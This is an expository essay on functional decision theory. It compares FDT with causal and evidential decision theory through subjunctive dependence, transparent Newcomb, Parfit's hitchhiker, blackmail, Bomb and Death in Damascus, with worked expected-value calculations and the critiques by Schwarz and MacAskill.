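The last row has no dependence, although the predictor's record is as good as in the other two. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a statistician's defence of CDT, Neal (2026) rules out such a predictor by requiring her to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. He notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi took the stipulated accuracy to be overall accuracy, which allows the two rates to differ.

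Equal accuracy doesn't establish dependence either. The predictor who looks only at eye colour would be 99% accurate about both kinds of chooser if 99% of brown-eyed people took one box and the two groups were the same size, but her forecast still wouldn't depend on Fiona's function. Once Fiona has some other reason to think there is a link, the figure of 0.99 measures its strength.

Neal also requires that nothing the agent knows should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the option she chooses. A single accuracy variable with no arrows leading into it builds in much the same assumption. If Fiona were a philosopher and learned that most of the predictor's mistakes were about philosophers, she would need a more complicated graph.

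Uncertainty about whether a link exists calls for separate treatment. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which proposes a more workable version of FDT, has the agent look for a process in the world that matches her own decision process once inputs and outputs are relabelled. She gives the match a probability *p*, and assumes that with probability 1 − *p* the world behaves as CDT takes it to. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect link, one-boxing is worth $999,000 more if the match is real and $1,000 less if it isn't, so its expected advantage is

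*p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

Any *p* above 0.1% is enough to favour one-boxing. A predictor who copied the agent 0.1% of the time and otherwise tossed a coin would be right 50.05% of the time, which is the threshold Lewis found by a different method.

### Broader and narrower wordings

Levinstein and Soares describe the relation slightly differently. In the abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they describe implementations of the same function as giving identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. By that definition alone, the scribe's note would not subjunctively depend on the calculator. But their graphs also include causal arrows, so an FDT agent makes the same choice under either wording.

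*Cheating Death in Damascus* is more explicit about inputs. It says that copies of a function move in "lock-step", meaning that if one returned a certain output on a certain input, the others would return the same output on that input. Without this condition, a calculator adding 6288 and 1048 would be linked to one adding 2 and 2, since both compute addition. The paper also says that subjunctive dependence ignores time, so even a forecast made before an agent was born can depend on her function.

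Levinstein and Soares extend the relation beyond exact copies. A predictor who runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent should still give a forecast that varies with the agent's output, and they say that FDT needs a theory of "functional similarity" to cover this case. They also allow for a predictor who runs no model of the agent at all. In the case that gives their paper its title, Death has already predicted which city a man will be in tomorrow, and may have done so by looking it up in an appointment book. They hold that if the man thinks the book is reliable, he should think that its entry depends on his algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with their verdict on the eye-colour predictor, who is also reliable and also runs no model of the agent. Presumably a process that tracks the man's reasoning produced the book's entry, but they don't describe that process.

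One could instead define the relation in terms of source code, the program that an agent runs. On this definition, a forecast depends on an agent to the extent that the correlation between the forecast and her act would hold whatever code she ran. The eye-colour predictor fails this test, because a designer could give a blue-eyed agent code that takes one box, and the forecast would then be wrong. A predictor who reads and simulates the agent's code passes, because the forecast would be correct whatever code the designer wrote.

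This version is attractive mainly because it seems to cover predictors who never compute the agent's function, but the original definition can handle at least some of these predictors too. Suppose a predictor has watched an agent play Newcomb's problem 100 times, and fills box B if she took one box in more than half of those games. The predictor only counts her past choices, but her earlier selves computed her decision function when they made those choices. The function determined the choices, which caused the record, which caused the forecast.

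Both definitions have problems if the agent changes how she plays. If she has new code, her record reflects a function she no longer computes. She could also keep the same function and give it the game number as an input. If she took one box in 51 games out of every 100 and both boxes in the other 49, a predictor who continued counting this way would always fill the box, and she would average $1,000,490 a game. Her choice in any one game would then be only loosely connected to the forecast for that game.

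The source-code test differs from the original in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If a designer rewrites only one twin's code, the twins' choices may no longer match. To preserve the correlation, one has to say that choosing the agent's code also chooses the code of every copy of her, which requires a prior account of what counts as a copy. The test also suits a designer better than an agent who is making a decision. Fiona can't rewrite her own code, and FDT asks her to suppose that the function she already has gives a different output.

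### Five cases compared

The table applies the strict definition, the broader "would be different" test and the source-code test to the same cases. For the scribe, the function is the one the calculator computes, and the source code is the calculator's program. The predictor simulates the agent accurately.

| Case | Do both compute the same function? | Would it differ if the function's output differed? | Does the correlation survive any choice of source code? |
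|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's choice | Yes | Yes | Only if the choice covers the twin's code |
| Simulating predictor's forecast | Yes, through her simulation | Yes | Yes, if she simulates the chosen code |
| Scribe's note | Doubtful, since she only copies | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of the other pink calculator | No | No | No |
| Cancer caused by the lesion | No | No | No |

All three tests exclude the calculators' colours and the lesion and include the simulating predictor, so they support one-boxing and smoking, the combination FDT was meant to deliver. Their differences over the scribe matter little in practice, because every version of the theory lets the agent consider what her act causes. Their differences over the twin matter more, because an agent who denies that her twin's choice depends on hers will defect.

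*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the same answers for the simulator, the copy and the lesion, but adds the condition that the agent must gain something by acting on the match. In a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag, an agent who already hunts the stag by default gains nothing from knowing that her partner is a copy, so she follows CDT and ignores the match. The condition determines when an agent should use a link and doesn't affect whether the link exists.

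### What the definition leaves unspecified

Yudkowsky and Soares require an agent's hypotheticals to change all and only those things that subjunctively depend on her function's output. But their definition covers only the behaviour of systems that compute the same function. It includes no test for whether a physical system computes a given function, and philosophers disagree about whether this is an objective fact. It also doesn't determine how much the output of an imperfect model of the agent should change when she supposes that her own output is different.

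The definition also doesn't specify which inputs have to match. Twins in separate rooms have slightly different observations, and each cares about her own payoff. They evaluate their function on the same inputs only if we treat the room number as irrelevant and count "my payoff" as the same goal for both of them.

Sharing a function also doesn't cover systems that compute something different but related. Dai's program that returns only the first bit of another program's output doesn't compute the same function, but its output would change if that first bit did. The broader test includes this program, but only because the connection is obvious. For a less obvious pair of computations, the agent would have to know what else would be different if her function returned something it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares set aside how she could work this out, and observe that people already do it to some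 extent when they notice that someone is predicting them.

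## How observations change the point of intervention

FDT's second difference from CDT matters when the agent observes something relevant before she chooses. A CDT agent conditions on the observation *x*, but an FDT agent keeps her initial probabilities. The FDT agent's graph has a separate node for her function's output on each possible observation, and *x* determines which node she sets.

Because she doesn't update on *x*, her hypotheticals can include worlds in which she never saw *x*. She values the output *a* as

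P(*x* if *a*) × (average value of the worlds where she sees *x* and does *a*) + P(not *x* if *a*) × (average value of the worlds where she doesn't see *x*),

where "if *a*" is short for "if her function returned *a* on seeing *x*".

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that someone who judges her options by her earlier beliefs will fail to act on what she has learned. He imagines a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Judging by her earlier beliefs, he argues, she will still order avocado. Abram Demski, who supports FDT, replied in the comments that she is choosing a response to what she has learned, and that even by her earlier beliefs, it is better to order hummus if she finds that she prefers it.

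To see why, suppose she was 70% sure that she would prefer avocado, and that her favourite sandwich is worth $5 to her and the other $3. Her output on "I prefer hummus" matters only in the 30% of cases where she finds that she prefers hummus. Choosing hummus in those cases adds 0.3 × $5 = $1.50 to her expected value and choosing avocado adds 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, while everything else stays the same. If she updated first, she would compare $5 with $3 and make the same choice. The two methods can disagree only when her output on *x* affects something besides what she does after seeing *x*, such as whether she sees *x* at all.

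### The transparent boxes

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Carl, the CDT agent, updates on what he sees. If he sees that box B is full, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking only box B is worth $1,000,000, so he takes both. An EDT agent also takes both, although she takes only box B when she can't see inside. The predictor can foresee this, so both agents nearly always find box B empty.

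Fiona's graph has one node for her output on seeing box B full and another for her output on seeing it empty. The prediction depends on the "full" node and controls what she sees, and therefore which node determines her action. Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes on seeing B empty.

If she sets the "full" node to *one-box*, the predictor foresees it 99% of the time and Fiona takes the million. In the other 1% of cases, B is empty and the "empty" node controls her act:

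0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*.

If she sets it to *two-box*, she finds B full only when the predictor makes a mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) One-boxing is worth at least $979,010 more in expectation for any value of *q*, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind when she sees a full box. The correct value of *q* is 1, because what she does on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the prediction, so she may as well take the $1,000.

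She makes this calculation while looking at the million, yet in her hypothetical for two-boxing, the box is 99% likely to be empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, she reasons that her present thoughts are what her function does on seeing a full box. The predictor has modelled those thoughts, and they may or may not be what controls her body. If they end in *two-box*, she is probably not standing in front of a full box. If she set the node and then also updated on the full box, she would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and two-box, as Carl does.

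The predictor does not have to be very accurate for Fiona to behave like this. With *q* at 1, one-boxing does better whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03%. Fiona therefore leaves $1,000 that she can see even when the predictor is right only 51% of the time, which is harder to accept than the same choice at 99%.

The FDT agent's choice also depends on exactly what the predictor forecasts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post that draws on his referee report for a philosophy journal, Schwarz describes a demon that simply predicts whether a participant will take one box. The FDT agent takes only box B, even when she sees that it is empty. That makes sense if the demon's forecast covers her response to an empty box. Under Drescher's rule, the forecast doesn't cover that response, so Fiona takes both boxes.

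### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people think it obvious that one should take both transparent boxes, and equally obvious that one should keep one's word in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safely in the city?

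Once in the city, Carl sees nothing to gain by paying, and neither does an EDT agent who already knows she is safe. Both can predict this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. Fiona sets her output for the observation "I am in the city" to *pay*, because if that output were to refuse, she would probably never get there.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem again. In each case someone confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 after receiving it. The payoffs match exactly, provided that the agent takes both boxes when B is empty:

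| Transparent Newcomb problem | Payoff | Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees B full, takes only B | $1,000,000 | Reaches the city, pays | −$1,000 |
| Sees B full, takes both | $1,001,000 | Reaches the city, refuses | $0 |
| Sees B empty, takes both | $1,000 | Stays in the desert | −$1,000,000 |

Each of the hitchhiker's payoffs is $1,001,000 lower than the corresponding payoff in the previous problem, and subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change which option is best. Fiona values paying at −$10,990 and refusing at −$990,000, so the difference is still $979,010.

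Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the conflicting intuitions come from how the two stories are told. The Newcomb story draws attention to money left in a box, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert and to the betrayal of someone who saved the agent's life. If a reader thinks the betrayal is a real reason to pay, it belongs in the payoffs, and the problem is then no longer the one in the table. The equivalence means that anyone who wants to judge the two cases differently must find a difference outside the payoffs and probabilities, but it does not show that paying and one-boxing are both right.

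### Two kinds of blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, an agent receives a letter from a blackmailer who has information that incriminates them both. The blackmailer has written a program that, once running, will publish the information, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program after it starts, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay on receiving the letter, and she predicts perfectly.

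Carl and the EDT agent pay, since losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. Fiona instead chooses what her decision function outputs for the input "letter received". If the output is *pay*, the blackmailer runs the program and Fiona loses $1,000. If it is *refuse*, the blackmailer predicts this and doesn't run the program, so Fiona loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and against a perfect predictor she never gets a letter.

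Now let the blackmailer be fallible, and let *e* be the probability that she mistakes someone who would refuse for someone who would pay. Returning *refuse* costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average, against $1,000 for returning *pay*, so Fiona refuses when *e* is below 0.1% and pays when it is above. At 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average. If Fiona does get a letter at that error rate, she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000, and she still refuses. At 0.11% the average cost is $1,100, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, but the cost there is only $110. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

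Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised XOR blackmail to challenge EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things holds: the rumour is false and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all this.

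An EDT agent who has the letter reasons that she has no termites if she pays and has them if she refuses, so she pays. Noticing her own inclinations beforehand (the tickle defence) helped her in the smoking lesion problem, but it doesn't help here. Anyone who can predict her this well can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites.

Carl and Fiona both refuse. Carl refuses because paying would make him $1,000 poorer without affecting whether he has termites. Fiona considers all the worlds she thought possible before the letter came. Across those worlds, her output affects when she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. Suppose she gave termites a 10% chance. If her output on the letter is *pay*, the letter comes only when the house is sound, so she loses $1,000 in 90% of cases and $1,000,000 to termites in the other 10%, an average of $100,900. If her output is *refuse*,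 the letter comes only when she has termites, and her average loss is $100,000.

If Carl and Fiona both received the letter, have termites, and refused to pay, they would disagree about what would have happened had they paid. Carl thinks the letter would still have come and he would have lost another $1,000, which would mean that a predictor he knows to be infallible had made a mistake. Fiona thinks the letter would not have come, though her house would still be infested. This keeps the predictor infallible but contradicts the fact that she received the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that both hypotheticals contain an impossibility, and they see the difference between them as practical.

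### Valuing an act by worlds without it

Fiona refuses to pay a perfect blackmailer because of a hypothetical in which no letter comes, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that FDT sometimes evaluates an act only by scenarios in which the agent does not perform it. In mechanical blackmail with a 0.09% error rate, the hypothetical used to evaluate refusing gives Fiona only a 0.09% chance of receiving a letter and refusing.

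Schwarz argues that a world in which the agent never refuses can't be what would happen if she refused, because "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. The supposition has to be that FDT returns *refuse* in this problem, and he recommends that FDT's proponents say only that. The same point affects Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT as much as for CDT. As Schwarz reads it, the theorem requires an agent who supposes an act to suppose a world in which the act takes place. FDT's suppositions break that condition in blackmail cases, so the theorem as it stands doesn't apply to FDT.

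Schwarz's other complaint is more basic. He imagines a blackmailer who demands one dollar to keep a ruinous secret, predicts very reliably, and will never be able to learn from what the victim does. The victim has already received the demand, so avoiding it is no longer one of her options. Schwarz therefore thinks it is irrelevant that she would probably have avoided it by being a different kind of person. He grants that he can't prove this to someone who disagrees. One of FDT's defenders answered that the victim may be a hypothetical version of the agent, and that her decision determines whether she is. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

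People sometimes value a planned response because it can prevent the situation that calls for it. LessWrong's page on updateless decision theory gives the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If he believes her, he won't steal, and she never has to carry out the threat. Standard game theory still excludes her threat, because after a theft she would do better to let the matter go. The threat therefore violates subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be the best available from every point in the game, including points that the plan itself makes unlikely. Updateless decision theory drops this condition, which Fiona's refusal violates in the same way. But Alice's example supports choosing the threat before Bob decides whether to steal, whereas Schwarz's victim chooses after the blackmailer has acted.

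### Setting a whole policy

An agent who judges her response to a letter by worlds without letters could also choose her responses to every possible observation at once. Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer this version of FDT, in which the agent intervenes on her function's whole policy, meaning its output on every possible observation, and then takes the action the best policy prescribes for what she has seen. They use the simpler version because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in problems with several agents.

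The same change separates two versions of Dai's updateless theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the later one as a calculation over every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E).

E ranges over the ways the world might go, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(*f*, E) is the probability that Dai's "mathematical intuition" assigns to E if the agent implements *f*. The agent finds the best *f* without using any observation, so she only has to do it once. When she receives the input X, she returns *f*(X).

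For the transparent boxes there are four policies.

| On seeing B full | On seeing B empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

Fiona reaches the best policy by setting her output for each observation separately, because the best output on "full" doesn't depend on what she would do on "empty", and vice versa.

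LessWrong describes a case in which an agent's choice can depend on whether she sets a single output or a whole policy. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and asks her to choose between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and he pays her nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose it lands heads, and let *r* be her probability that she would choose $10 on tails. If she sets only her output on heads and treats her output on tails as unaffected, choosing $20 has an expected value of $20 × (1 − *r*), and choosing $10 has an expected value of $10 × *r*. She therefore picks $10 whenever *r* is above two-thirds. If she is equally confident when the coin lands tails that she would choose $10 on heads, she picks $10 then too, so her prediction is correct in both cases. An agent who sets a whole policy compares "always $20"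 with "always $10" and takes $20.

Adding an arrow to the single-output version so that the two outputs change together gets her the $20, but it doesn't help if the rules instead offer options A and B and pay $10 only if her answers to heads and tails differ. An agent who thinks her two outputs must match would expect nothing from either option, while the policy "A on heads, B on tails" earns $10 every time. Only one person takes part in each game, so both games fit Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about several agents only if we count her simulation as another agent.

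### Bomb and Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's best-known objection also starts from an agent who can see what the predictor did. In his case, Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

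The argument against FDT runs as follows.

1. An agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each act would pay her, should choose the act that pays most. MacAskill calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain of both things. Left means burning to death, and Right means losing $100.
3. Losing $100 is much better than burning to death, so she should take Right.
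4. FDT recommends Left.

If all four are true, FDT recommends an act the agent should not perform. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory has to respect Guaranteed Payoffs, because expected utility is a tool for handling uncertainty and there is none here. He considers the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact. He replies that she is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a principle about near-certainty would work just as well.

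Whether FDT recommends Left depends on how bad burning to death is. Let L be its cost in dollars, and suppose for now that the simulation was shown the same bomb and note. If Fiona's output on seeing them is *Left*, the predictor almost always foresees this and leaves Left empty, so she takes it for free. She burns once in a trillion trillion cases, for an average cost of L/10²⁴. If her output is *Right*, she almost always pays $100. She therefore takes Left if L is less than about $10²⁶, a hundred trillion trillion dollars. With a failure rate of one in a million, she would take Left only if she valued avoiding that death at less than about $100 million.

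One commenter on MacAskill's critique suspects that much of the case's force comes from these extreme numbers. Most people, he says, would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, for reasons unrelated to FDT. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. Fiona would then take Left whenever the failure rate was below one in eleven. This makes the case less horrifying but doesn't answer the objection, because she would still knowingly choose to lose $1,000 when she could lose $100.

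The story also doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the predictor showed it an empty Left box, the forecast depends on Fiona's output for "no bomb", which is *Left*. Her output for "bomb" then has no effect on the forecast, and the bomb is there because the predictor made a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. In that case FDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does. His objection therefore works only if the simulation saw the bomb and the note.

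That version casts doubt on the claim that the agent is certain what Left would do. A simulation accurate enough to share her evidence would also believe that the predictor died long ago. If simulations have experiences, the agent can't rule out that she is one. If she is, taking Left burns nobody and ensures that the real agent finds an empty box. Another commenter concludes that an agent disposed to take Left who sees the bomb is almost certainly the simulation, because such an agent always encounters the bomb in simulation but almost never in reality.

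A sympathetic commenter pointed out a gap in this reply. Suppose the agent cares only about herself, meaning whoever is now looking at the bomb. If she is the simulation, it ends when she chooses, so her choice doesn't affect her. If she is real, Left burns her. So she should take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utilities apply to whole histories of the world with no marker for "me", and the commenter allowed that human values may well include such a marker. Someone objected that even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes but, when told that she hadn't done so, conceded that Right then seemed rational.

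Demski rejects Guaranteed Payoffs itself. In his comments, he argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a response by the probabilities in that account. By those probabilities, Left does better a trillion trillion times for each time it does worse. He compares objecting that this agent can see the bomb to a gambler complaining about an excellent bet because he now knows he has lost it. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has nothing left to choose once the dice have fallen, whereas the agent in Bomb can still take Right.

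A MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a better comparison. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she wins $2 or loses $1. Whoever loses can back out, but the predictor will honour her win only if it predicts that she would pay after a loss. If she loses, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to back out, since paying costs $1 and backing out costs nothing. Yet an agent who would back out never collects anything, while one who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average.

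Several commenters noted that Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same problem for Guaranteed Payoffs. Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, no uncertainty remains and paying is $1,000 worse than not paying, so the principle rules out paying. MacAskill can accept this because he thinks we should assess acts and dispositions separately. On his view, it may be best to be someone who pays even though paying is the wrong act. The case therefore counts against Guaranteed Payoffs only for readers who think paying is itself rational.

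Even those readers might hesitate over Bomb. Fiona confirms the driver's prediction when she pays, and she is in the city because she is the kind of agent who pays. But if she takes the box with the bomb, she proves the predictor wrong, and her disposition made it almost impossible for her to be in that situation. The same is true if she refuses a blackmail letter she has actually received, when the error rate is 0.09%. FDT's formula treats all these cases alike because it weights each world by its probability under the supposed output and gives no extra weight to the world the agent sees.

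## Arguments for and against intervening on the function

People react so differently to Bomb and the blackmail cases that neither side can settle the dispute by citing them. FDT's supporters also argue more generally that CDT agents must imagine things they believe won't happen, that FDT agents earn more, and that an agent who follows FDT never needs to precommit or avoid information. Causal decision theorists reply with the principle of dominance, and some philosophers propose ways to reach similar choices without intervening on a mathematical function.

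### Death in Damascus

A traveller meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book that lists where to find each person, and he is known to predict people perfectly. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her. She can stay in Damascus for free or flee to Aleppo for $1,000.

Fiona, the FDT agent, stays in Damascus. If her function returned *flee*, the book would list Aleppo, and she would die there $1,000 poorer. If it returned *stay*, she would die in Damascus but keep the $1,000.

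Carl, the CDT agent, treats Death's location as something his act can't change. Let *q* be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Since Death predicts perfectly, *q* is also his probability that he himself will stay. His options are worth

stay: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000

flee: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

If Carl is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he prefers to flee. But once he expects to flee, he should expect to find Death in Aleppo, so he then prefers to stay. Gibbard and Harper, who made the story famous among philosophers, called CDT unstable here, because any reason Carl has for thinking he will do one thing is a reason for doing the other.

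James Joyce proposed a way for Carl to stop going back and forth. Carl treats the result of each calculation as evidence about what he will do. When he finds that fleeing looks better, he becomes somewhat more confident that he will flee, and so that Death will be in Aleppo, and he calculates again. He stops when both options are worth the same amount, $499,500, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 50.05% and fleeing 49.95%.

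Causal theorists disagree about what Carl should do next. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius, whose proposal is similar, thinks CDT tells Carl only what to believe at this point. The 2017 workshop version of that paper has Carl toss a mental coin weighted to match his probabilities. Without the coin, his beliefs could be badly calibrated, for example if he often faced such problems and thought each time that he was 50.05% likely to stay, but stayed 90% of the time. Death can predict the coin, which only seems random to Carl, so Carl always dies, and almost half the time he also pays $1,000 to flee.

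Yudkowsky and Soares blame the hypotheticals that Carl uses. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Carl believes that Death will be in whichever city he goes to.
2. When he evaluates fleeing, CDT has him imagine reaching Aleppo while Death is as likely to be in Damascus as before.
3. An agent should not evaluate an act by a hypothetical that conflicts with what he believes will accompany the act.
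4. So Carl should not evaluate his options as CDT tells him to.

Another of their examples shows that the third premise is too strong. An agent must choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she nearly always takes the $1. She then believes that if she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has probably struck her. An EDT agent with this belief takes the $1, because she would probably end up $900 worse off if she took the $100. Carl and Fiona both ignore the correlation and take the $100.

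In this case, Fiona's hypothetical conflicts with what she believes will accompany taking the $100, so premise 3 would count against FDT too. Yudkowsky and Soares need the narrower premise that a hypothetical should preserve correlations arising from subjunctive dependence. But preserving those correlations is what FDT adds to CDT, so a causal theorist has been given no independent reason to accept the premise.

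Schwarz also rejects their description of what Carl imagines. They say he imagines his act changing while the output of his decision function stays the same, as if a working calculator showed the wrong sum. Schwarz answers that a causal theorist who asks what would happen if an agent took one box is considering a scenario in which the agent's function returns *one-box*. The contents of the box stay fixed, so in some of these scenarios the predictor has made a mistake. That would contradict the story if the predictor is supposed to be perfect, but it wouldn't be a logical impossibility like a false sum.

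### Paying for a random coin

A case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed challenges CDT more strongly, because it shows that Carl's hypotheticals can leave him worse off. Someone offers to sell Carl a random coin for $1. Death can predict whether Carl will buy the coin but not how it will land, so if Carl flips it to choose his city, he has a 50% chance of surviving.

In Carl's hypotheticals, the coin makes him stay half the time and flee half the time, which is worth

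½ × (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + ½ × (*q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000) = $499,500

whatever *q* is. After he pays for the coin, this falls to $499,499. Since $499,500 is the average of the values of staying and fleeing, at least one of those options is always worth that much without the coin, and he declines to buy it. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the value as $500,500, which counts staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of counting fleeing as a cost. Carl's choice is the same either way.)

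But Carl believes he will certainly die if he declines and that he has an even chance of living if he buys. Those beliefs make the coin worth about half a million dollars to him.

Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin in practice, though they allow in a note that some version of CDT might recommend buying it. But Schwarz says that most causal theorists would deny that CDT gets the case wrong. His post *Dicing with death* shows why CDT seems to recommend refusing the coin. An agent who is completely undecided thinks she would have a 50% chance of surviving whether she stayed or fled, and the coin can't improve on that.

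Elsewhere, Schwarz suggests that when no act is best on the supposition that the agent chooses it, she should be in a stable state of indecision, in which she prefers no definite option to remaining undecided. Carl is in this state at 50.05%, but that doesn't obviously give him a reason to buy the coin. If indecision is worth the average of his options, it is worth $499,500, a dollar more than the coin. A causal theorist can consistently accept this, just as she accepts two-boxing, because Death is already committed to one city and the coin doesn't affect which.

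The coin case is good evidence against the versions of CDT that refuse the coin, at least for anyone who finds that answer incredible. It is weaker evidence for FDT, because an EDT agent also buys the coin. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gets the right answer for the wrong reason, since it would respond the same way to a correlation without subjunctive dependence. They use cases such as XOR blackmail to show that this matters.

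### Earning more in fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on an argument from utility:

1. In every fair problem, FDT agents do at least as well as CDT and EDT agents, and in some they do better.
2. The correct theory of rational choice is the one whose followers do best in fair problems.
3. So, among these three theories, FDT is the correct one.

Defenders of functional decision theory informally define a fair problem as one in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They need this restriction because someone could reward agents for following any theory. For example, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, but that would not make it a good theory. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she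 gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, regardless of how they reach that decision.

They have not proved the first premise. They say they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they have no formal definition of fairness to test it against. One of their examples shows why fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone punishes anybody who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona. If there are two buttons and the copy presses the left one, Carl can escape punishment by pressing the right one, but Fiona can't, because she always does what her copy does. The game still seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, because its rule doesn't mention decision theories and treats everyone who presses the left button alike.

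Yudkowsky and Soares think this game is unfair to Fiona. They would rather compare her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of Carl. But they don't know how to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, or whether a match always exists.

Schwarz objects that the informal definition of a fair problem leaves "depends" ambiguous. If the outcome can depend on behaviour in the evidential sense, EDT will often do better than FDT. If the dependence has to be causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's payoff also depends on the contents of a box she can't affect. He grants that on one reading FDT agents earn more over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

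The second premise is even more doubtful. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill asks whether Yudkowsky and Soares are scoring acts, agents or decision procedures. He compares the difference to chess, where checkmate wins the game, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. In his view, CDT and EDT set the standard for a right act, as the rules about checkmate do for a win. If the argument from utility is about which procedure is best to follow, then FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT.

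MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best answer to that question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope she followed something else. He adds that in ordinary life the best procedure for her would be a collection of rough rules, because no human brain can do the calculations that any of the three theories requires.

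Schwarz's version of the worry is about which agents to compare. The choice matters a lot in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where Fiona leaves the $1,000 when she sees a full box and Carl takes it.

| | Fiona | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing B full | 99% | 1% |
| Payoff after seeing B full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff after seeing B empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone who enters | $990,010 | $11,000 |

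When Carl and Fiona see the same boxes, Carl never does worse, but he does far worse on average because he rarely sees a full one. The bottom row includes the benefit Fiona gets from having better options because of her disposition, just as it would include the benefit of not receiving blackmail letters. Schwarz agrees that someone designing an agent should count these effects. But to judge whether a choice is rational, he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

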